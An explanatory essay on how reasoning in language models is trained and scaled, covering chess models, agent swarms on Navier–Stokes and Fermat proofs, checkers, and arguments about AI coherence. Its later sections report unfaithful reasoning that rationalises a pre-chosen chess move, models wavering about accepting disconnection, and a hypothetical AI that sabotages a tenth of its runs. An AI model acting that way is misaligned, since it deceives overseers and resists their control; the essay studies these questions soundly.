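The length of the reasoning is also a poor measure of how much it achieves. On Artificial Analysis's general index of intelligence, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score at their highest settings, but Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable about 78,000.

### How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning

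Language models learn some habits of reasoning from human text, and just asking early models to work step by step improved their answers. Reinforcement learning makes these habits much stronger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way, and papers on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 then described the methods used to train those models.

The training resembles the policy-gradient methods for games. The written answer takes the place of the game, and each token is an action. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks which of them are right. Let r₁ to r_G be the rewards for G attempts, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple form, the advantage of attempt i is

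A_i = r_i − the mean of r₁, …, r_G.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, including any useless steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. Useless steps occur in wrong attempts too, so over many problems the changes to their probability tend to cancel out. The habits that remain are those that make a right answer more likely, such as breaking up a problem, checking a result or starting again.

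The reward doesn't depend on length. The reasoning gets longer because these habits take up text, and because attempts that use them succeed more often on difficult problems. However, part of the growth can be an unintended effect of the training formula. The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 400-token one, so training does less to discourage long failures. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* used a later version without this division.

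If all attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Self-play in chess had the same difficulty, because it rarely recovered moves that the network had given almost no probability. For this reason, training in the chess study began with examples of good play.

### Turning reasoning into quicker answers

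Once a model has found good answers by reasoning at length, developers can train another model on those answers. What the new model learns depends on how much of the reasoning the training data includes. When the data includes all of it, as it did for the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the new model mainly learns to reason in the same way and still writes a lot before it answers.

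If the written reasoning is left out of the training data, the new model has to learn to go directly from the question to the answer. This is the language-model counterpart of AlphaZero learning from its own searches. Baherwani and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Deng and colleagues removed the written steps a few at a time during training. The resulting model solved over half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with no visible reasoning.

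This has a limit, because the direct route has to fit into one forward pass. He and colleagues argue that developers can shorten reasoning to the steps that build on one another, but that cutting further lowers accuracy. Short pieces of reasoning will therefore probably turn into quick answers over time, while models keep using written reasoning for problems that need longer chains. For example, a model that no longer has to write out a routine multiplication can use its written reasoning to decide what to multiply.

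### A written search tree in chess

Chess allows a more exact comparison, because the same model can play with a tree search, with a written search or with neither. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built such a model at Google DeepMind and described it in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as the company's Gemini language models, but it learned only from the text of board games, with move values from game engines. Given a position, it can list the legal moves with a value for each and then give the move it selects, so even its play without search takes many forward passes per move.

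In external search, as Schultz and colleagues call it, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and gets the moves and values from the model. The model also writes out the position that follows each move, so the program doesn't need the rules of the game. The model wrote the correct position for 99.6% of randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
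|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The ratings come from a tournament that included versions of Stockfish with known ratings. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the searching versions are inaccurate, because those versions would be too slow for the blitz games on which the known ratings are based. The order is still clear, and 2,000 simulations added 340 points on the tournament's own scale.

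Internal search needs no outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out search trees as text, using example trees with values from Stockfish. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model then writes down the moves, the resulting positions and their values, and its choice. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after following three candidate moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

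The model played better when prompted for larger trees, which went up to four moves wide and two steps deep in the tests. It produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of nearly 6,000 positions. This shows that a language model can learn to carry out a search accurately in text. But the model learned this by copying trees in a fixed format, and the prompt set their size, whereas a reasoning model has to choose what to examine and when to stop.

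### Chess reasoning learned from rewards

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, an April 2026 study, tried to teach a general language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to reason about chess in ordinary prose. It first trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers to chess questions.

One set of examples described a tree search in words, and on its own it did more harm than good. Most of the text was stock phrases, and few of the words depended on the position. After a short training run, a small test model gave 71% of the tokens in that text a probability above 99.5%. Schultz and colleagues' trees were much more compact, which may be one reason they worked.

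Two other sets worked much better. One gave only the best move in a position, and the other gave the best line for four to six half-moves, followed by its effect on the evaluation. After reinforcement learning, models trained on either set performed about equally well. The model trained on lines usually chose the move that its reasoning supported. However, the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that had little to do with the move it then played, according to another language model that compared the reasoning with the move.

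The second model's moves still improved during reinforcement learning, and not because it wrote more. The researchers suggest that it may have chosen a move first and then written a justification. If so, training meant to improve its reasoning mainly improved its intuition. A mismatch between the text and the move doesn't prove this, since the text could still have influenced the choice less obviously. Replacing the reasoning with filler, as He and colleagues did in mathematics, would test this more directly.

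The study's best model did better than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several sets of chess questions, but it played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. The researchers suspect that their model was trained on too few opening positions.

### Distilling analysis into a chess model

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, moved the results of a search back into a model's first answer, and did so in words. Their model, QUEEN, connects a small language model to one of Leela's chess networks. It writes an analysis of the position before it names its move. Each round of training went as follows:

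1. The model analysed a position and suggested three moves.
2. It analysed each of the three resulting positions separately.
3. Another language model combined these analyses into one explanation of the original position.
4. QUEEN learned to write this explanation directly from the original position.

This is expert iteration with explanations in place of visit counts. Stockfish supplied a good move when all three suggestions were mistakes, and filtered out explanations that led to worse play. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, although it fell by about 100 points in one round.

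Much of the skill came from Leela's chess network. In a test before these rounds, the model avoided a mistake on the first move of 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for a version that received the position as text, without the network. But in positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network's more than half the time.

### General models at chess

Older general models played chess badly, but they did much better with reasoning. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and the others 0.7%, mostly because the others often failed to give a valid move. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium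 reduced its blunders from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%.

These models still played chess poorly after reasoning. The best one that Kolasani and colleagues rated against a chess engine, o3 at low effort, reached only 758 on Chess.com's scale. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which predicts the next move directly, had reached 1755 against bots on Lichess. The rating scales and test rules differ, but those differences can't explain the whole gap. A model that has learned from many games can evidently play better without reasoning than another model does after reasoning.

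Newer models are much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs and converted the results to the Lichess scale for human players. All the general models used high reasoning effort.

| Player | Rating | First move not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% |

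The last column covers 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. By the standard formula, ratings based on 32 games have a margin of error of at least 120 points in either direction, so Gemini's lead over Sol could be due to chance, but QUEEN's lead over both is clear. QUEEN's rating is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess, but a short match against programs is weak evidence that it plays at that level. The comparison does not include newer general models such as GPT-6 Astra.

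The general models are weak at chess because they lack training in it, not because of the design of language models. Schultz and colleagues' model is a transformer of the same type, and *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a version of the Llama language model trained on chess. Gemini reached 2201 after long reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues' network, a tiny fraction of Gemini's size, reached 2895 against people on Lichess with no written reasoning, almost 700 points higher. A single game by GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. Even with high reasoning effort, its first move was a mistake in about one in eight of the ordinary positions. Reasoning can correct a poor first impression, but the model has to judge the alternatives with the same limited knowledge of chess.

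## Research problems solved by many attempts and a checker

Proposing more chess moves helps a language model little if it judges them poorly. But in some fields, a separate program can judge the attempts. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. A model that writes proofs in Lean can be wrong on most attempts and still find a correct proof. Several of the best-known AI results of 2026 relied on such checks, but the amount of search they used varied by a factor of millions.

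### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 will succeed 99% of the time. Without a checker, no one would know which of the 500 answers to believe.

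Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the others. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of the problems, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

Different models can also fail on the same problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics to five agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The other four solved between 21 and 46, and all of them failed on the problem that Astra missed. If each agent's failures had fallen at random among the problems, all five would have missed the same one less than 1% of the time. The problem asked for an equation that produces a given curve. The agents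 apparently failed because the solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

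OpenAI's staff varied the attempts by giving groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the motion stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, much as a tree search gives more simulations to a promising move, and showed them this solution. They also pooled the most useful ideas from each group. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

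The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply because later attempts built on earlier ones. The agents had to recognise promising arguments mainly by reasoning and running code. They couldn't rely on Lean to reject bad proofs during the search, because GPT-6 Astra only wrote the Lean version after they had found their proof. Writing and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they evidently did a lot of thinking between messages.

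Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The proportional share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

The effort began after OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI later linked the rumour to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of who deserves credit. OpenAI denies having seen the mathematicians' work before they released it, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It is therefore hard to say how much of the idea came from the agents' search.

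### A proof in thirty thousand pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic took 11 days to formalize a simplified version of the proof, rewriting it in Lean with every step spelled out. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people only wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

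The finished proof contains n = 29,511 theorems. If a model proved each one correctly with probability q and nothing checked the results, the whole proof would be correct with probability

qⁿ,

which for q = 99.9% is about one in 7 trillion. With a checker, a failed proof costs only another attempt, and the expected number of attempts is

n / q.

Even a model that succeeded only 10% of the time would need about 295,000 attempts in total, if its attempts were independent. So the checker allows a model that often makes mistakes to produce long proofs.

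The agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, designed to keep each theorem's statement separate from its proof. The work on one theorem goes as follows:

1. An agent picks an unproved statement from a shared graph, which shows the other statements that each theorem depends on.
2. It writes a proof, which may rely on statements that no one has proved yet.
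3. Lean checks that the theorem follows from those statements.
4. Any unproved statements become tasks for other agents, and all agents can reuse the theorems that have proofs.

This lets agents work on the end of an argument before anyone has finished the beginning. When they proved the last open statement on the eleventh evening, the rest of the graph closed within seconds. Parallel agents usually do worse when every step depends on the others, as Anthropic's developers acknowledged in a 2025 account summarised in t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*. Prove2Me avoids much of this problem, but only if the statements connecting the pieces are true, so agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. One reviewer still approved a false lemma on the last day, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

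The table compares these projects with a second formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Result | Agents | Time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | open problem |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | open problem |
| Fermat, August | dozens | 11 days | published proof |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 30 hours | published proof |

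The second Fermat run, reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), was about nine times as fast as the first. It used 30,000 hours of agent time. The first run would have needed more than 110 agents to use as much, so the extra speed may have come mostly from running more agents at once.

### Results that took little search

GPT-6 Astra attempted each of Chandra and colleagues' 50 physics problems once. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. The attempts cost about $116 in total, or $2.33 each, and used about 18,000 output tokens per problem. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 7 million times as many tokens.

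These problems needed less search because known methods could solve them. In one, the agent had to adapt equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Even without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50, which suggests that it had memorized much of the relevant literature. It also wrote and ran programs before answering, but it seldom needed a second attempt.

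In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find the origin of some numbers that had puzzled cryptographers for 25 years. These "seeds" define elliptic curves that protect many internet connections. The US National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. A former employee had recalled making them by scrambling a joke phrase with a hash function. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the phrases and published a list of about 12,000 hashes for checking guesses.

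The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, so guessing phrases could not have worked. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model wrote a program to compare the seeds with 34 combinations of 1990s generators. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which pointed to the generator lrand48. The model then worked backwards to the clock time used to start each run. The seed for the widely used curve P-256, for example, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run started on August 16, 1997.

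A good guess about where to look made a long search unnecessary, and the answer was easy to check. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* explains that the recovered generator states reproduce all 160 bits of each seed exactly, which would be practically impossible by chance.

### Where the coherence comes from

The physics problems and the seeds were short enough for a single agent to keep track of the work. The Fermat project relied heavily on software outside the agents to keep the work coherent. In their first attempts, the agents had some success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me. The agents' other software changed too, so the improvement can't all be credited to the shared graph, but Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful in making up for the agents' failing memory.

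The finished proof still shows that its parts were written in isolation. About two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A mathematician who had the whole proof in mind would have stated that lemma once. Lean checks that the pieces are correct and fit together logically, but not that the proof is well organized.

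Individual agents also had to sustain long arguments. One wrote a 7,300-line proof that Lean accepted on the first try. This step took it just over two hours, though another agent had expected it to take weeks. The agent that wrote the proof was reusing difficult work from an earlier proof of its own. But the overall plan of the Fermat proof came from the published literature. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalize the theorem, said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalization can now do. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had no published proof to follow, so more of the plan had to come from the models and from the people who redirected them.

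People sometimes also have to push the model to keep trying. A Claude model at Anthropic spent 60 hours improving the best attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and effectively halved the strength of its keys. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from a staff member who complained during this research that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The staff member also had to insist that the model keep its original target and look for something worth publishing.

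Other projects needed less direction. Axiom Math used AI agents to formalize the Stacks Project, a reference work of more than 7,600 pages on algebraic geometry. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works at the company, told Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents had only a loose hierarchy and found many of their tasks themselves.

### Problems without a reliable checker

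A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers can make repeated attempts useless. Let f be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and suppose that it always accepts a right one. If a model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

Suppose 0.1% of attempts at a hard problem are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Only 9% of the accepted answers will then be correct. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise this share, because the checker keeps accepting wrong answers too. A second checker with the same error rate would raise it to 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same mistake.

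Teams can combine different kinds of checks to reduce this risk. After finding a new result related to the Riemann zeta function, a Claude model at Anthropic had other agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two mathematicians then examined it, while others produced a version in Lean.

Even Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of a few lines look correct. Anthropic also ran its Fermat proof through a separately written checker, so a bug like this could let a false proof through only if both checkers had it.

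A more common problem is that Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original claim. In Prove2Me, people therefore check the main goal, its definitions and the important milestones. They can leave the other statements to the agents, because a badly worded lemma may waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false goal. The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check because it takes only one line.

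Outside mathematics, checkers are usually weaker. Mediasat also reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing a prototype operating system. It boots on a laptop, but tests can only find the faults they are designed to detect. In physics, *PHYRD* (2026) warns that a number matching the reference answer doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. The reference answer can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

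No program can yet check whether a research question is worth asking. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is one reason agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. In their experience, agents dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to a more manageable question when the original is too hard. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems involving black holes and quantum gravity, but physicists had already chosen those problems.

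## Whether high capability requires long, coherent reasoning

Searchless chess suggests a broader argument about AI, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A network plays chess at master strength without explicit search.
2. It does this without long reasoning about each move.
3. Master-strength chess is a demanding skill that people exercise through long reasoning.
4. Other demanding work resembles chess in the respects that make searchless play possible.
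5. So an AI system could become highly capable in general without long, coherent reasoning.

There is good evidence that networks can reach master strength without search, although search still makes them much stronger. These networks also don't reason at length, because their forward pass allows only limited look-ahead.

Chess masters calculate long variations in slow games, but they also play very well in blitz, where they have only a few seconds for most moves. Much of their skill must therefore be recognition, so chess may need less reasoning than it appears to. The same might be true of other skills, or chess might be unusually well suited to recognition.

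One example is enough to refute the view that every demanding skill requires long reasoning. Whether capability in general can also be achieved without it depends on how closely other work resembles chess.

### Work that depends on the past

The best move in chess depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules that involve earlier moves, such as the one about repetition. A network can therefore learn to approximate the function from position to best move without remembering any plan.

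In open-ended work, the best action can depend on the whole history

h_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Suppose a client tells an engineer in the first week that a certain supplier is unreliable. In the sixth week, that supplier's parts fit the drawings as well as anyone else's. However well the engineer reads drawings, they won't reveal the client's remark. Someone has to have remembered it or written it down.

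Projects also often allow several good plans that don't mix. Suppose either of two designs takes n = 10 steps to build, and a step on one contributes nothing to the other. A worker who forgets the earlier choices and picks a design at random for each step needs an average of

2n · (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

steps to finish one of them, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. That comes to about 16.5 steps instead of 10. DeepMind's chess network had a mild form of this problem when it drifted between different mates in won positions.

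The waste disappears if the worker can see both half-built designs and always continues the more advanced one, because the unfinished work records the plan. A language model can also read its own earlier notes, and the shared graph of theorems served the same purpose for the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. In long video games, trained networks with a memory kept their actions consistent without search. The worker therefore lacks memory more than search, and a good enough record makes choosing the next step of a project more like choosing the next move in chess.

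Even with a record, someone has to decide what to write down before knowing what will matter, and the system has to respond well to histories unlike any in its training. With only ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences over 20 steps. Few projects have a program that can score every possible next step, as Stockfish did for DeepMind's chess network. When training hasn't prepared a system for a situation, the system has to work out a response on the spot, which may take long reasoning.

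Much open-ended work does not resemble chess, so the comparison supports only a weaker conclusion. Long projects require coherence, but some of it can come from records and trained habits, and the need for long reasoning depends on how unfamiliar the work is.

### Planners and trained responses

Many writers on AI risk have pictured a powerful AI as a planner. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge traces this picture to the early writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and describes the imagined AI as a direct optimizer of unbounded power. Such a system works out which actions would best achieve its goal, even if they are nothing like its past behaviour. More computation lets it search further, so its abilities could grow without new training data. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether it has the right goal.

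A chess program comes closest to this ideal, because it needs only the rules and enough computation to become arbitrarily good. But looking further ahead takes much more computation. If a planner considers all of 35 options at every step, ten times as much computation extends its look-ahead by only about 0.65 of a step (log 10 / log 35). Open-ended work usually has more options, as well as uncertain results and hidden facts. A practical planner therefore needs to narrow its search with trained judgement, as AlphaZero does.

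Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on trained responses. Its skills would stay close to what its training data covers, and more data and computation would bring steady but diminishing returns. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. Because the model has learned to predict present-day text, improving its predictions brings it closer to what people today would write under that title rather than to the real textbook.

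Chess supports part of this view, since networks lost hundreds of rating points when the pieces started on unfamiliar squares. But the textbook example applies best to a model that only imitates, not to one trained by reinforcement learning to produce answers that work. The long written search behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits the prediction of a hybrid, though the proof itself fits less well with the idea that such a system's skill stays near its training data.

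Training might also produce a planner that no one designed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues called such a planner a mesa-optimizer and warned that its goal could differ from the one its developers trained for. Millidge thinks a powerful mesa-optimizer is unlikely to form within the fixed length of one forward pass but could form across many linked passes.

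Later evidence is roughly consistent with this. The plans found in recurrent Sokoban agents go further than the look-ahead found inside a single pass of a chess network. Neither finding shows that these systems have goals of their own. The Sokoban agents planned to put boxes on targets, which is what their training rewarded.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent entities are less coherent, meaning they are less well described as pursuing one consistent set of goals. If so, a very intelligent AI would often be a "hot mess" that undermines itself. The scenario of an AI planning toward the wrong goal is based on the opposite assumption, that more intelligent systems are more coherent.

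Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 15 people. Four listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well a single, self-consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

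Using separate groups is a strength, because no one could adjust one ranking to fit the other. But the survey measured opinions, and simple behaviour is easier to explain with a single goal. An ant does few things, so it may look more coherent than a person who has a job, a family and a hobby. For institutions, the choice of entities could create the pattern by itself. If an organization can become well known through either intelligence or coherence, a list of famous organizations will leave out most that have neither, and the two qualities will seem to trade off.

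Lower coherence in this sense doesn't mean lower capability. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, gives the example of Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, though its activities probably fit together less well. Another commenter points out that AI companies train their systems to stay coherent over longer tasks. Any natural tendency towards incoherence would have to persist despite that training.

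### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned to measurements of AI models. They asked how much of a model's error is consistent from run to run and how much varies. Their starting point is a standard formula,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much single runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

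error-incoherence = variance / error.

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance in a model's answers across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. When this ratio is 0, the model always fails in the same way. When it is 1, the model's average answer is right, and all of its error comes from variation between runs.

One way to measure the error on a multiple-choice question is the Brier score. Write an answer as a list f, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the list for the right answer and m the average of f over many runs. Then

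average of |f − y|² = |m − y|² + average of |f − m|²,

where | |² means the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a question has four options, and a model chooses the right one in 40% of runs and each wrong one in 20%. Its average answer m is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2, so the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Variance accounts for 0.72 of this, so the error-incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6. If the model instead chose the same wrong option every time it was wrong, the average error would still be 1.2, but the error-incoherence would fall to 0.4.

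Hägele and colleagues mainly used a similar measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, and found the same patterns with the Brier score. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, the general knowledge test MMLU, and 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark. For the repairs, they compared which of a program's tests each attempt passed. They also asked the models safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

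Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting measured. On SWE-bench, where length was counted in actions instead of tokens, it rose fastest for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level. The models' answers to open-ended safety questions also varied more with longer reasoning. In one multiple-choice example, chosen because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run.

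### Larger models, larger budgets and repeated runs

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors throughout. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

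A separate experiment trained small transformers to act as optimizers. Each network learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

which is at x = b. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Larger ones ended closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps. Here variance has a different meaning from the one in the question tests. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated runs at one problem.

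Averaging E independent runs makes errors more consistent, because it divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. In the four-option example, averaging 32 runs reduces the variance from 0.72 to 0.0225 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers per question. This method works well for questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't always go back and average over other attempts.

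Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for every model but Sonnet 4. This complicates the main finding that errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer without being asked to. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more room to notice and correct mistakes.

### Difficulty as an explanation

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty may explain much of the link between length and error-incoherence. A model that has no firm answer may try several approaches and settle on a different one each time it is asked. Uncertainty would then cause both the long reasoning and the variation in answers.

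Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by dividing each question's runs at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, even though accuracy was similar in both halves. A similar comparison of action counts on SWE-bench gave the same result.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other properties of the questions could still explain the result. Many questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can support. Longer runs would then spread over more answers whatever model produced them. A run might also get longer because the model happened to start with an unhelpful approach. A better test would assign reasoning lengths at random. The budget experiment comes closest, and it found a small change in the opposite direction.

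### Two meanings of incoherence

The first version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's conclusions about dangerous AI depend on the word's normal meaning, which is different. Under the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and an even smaller bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

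Under the Brier score, a model that is right in a share p of its runs and always makes the same mistake in the others has an error of 2(1 − p) and a squared bias of 2(1 − p)². Its error-incoherence is therefore p. An AI that did its job in 90% of runs and sabotaged it in the same way in the other 10% would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though every failure served the same goal.

Error-incoherence also doesn't measure long-term coherence. An agent that abandons every project on the third day has low error-incoherence because it fails consistently, but it can't keep to a plan. Another agent might choose a different unwanted goal in each run and pursue it skilfully to the end. Its error-incoherence would be high, but each run could still be dangerous.

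A reply on the paper's behalf, posted under the critique, accepts that the term caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. It suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

The critique also disputes the emphasis on model size. As Gemma 3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent in four of five groups of MMLU questions, and the critique regards several of the opposite trends as noise. It adds that the small optimizer networks missed their target because they lacked ability, so their failure is little evidence of whether a capable AI would pursue the wrong goal. These objections are strong, but they leave the finding about reasoning length mostly intact, and Hägele and colleagues now describe that finding as their most robust result.

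They still regard it as some evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. However, the paper also gives a reason for caution, because it divides bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias may both approach zero. If the training objective is wrong, the remaining errors will then be consistent.

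### How long a task AI can complete

The research organization METR comes closer to measuring sustained work. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to one half. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

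The table shows how the horizon has grown. The last figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), and the others come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
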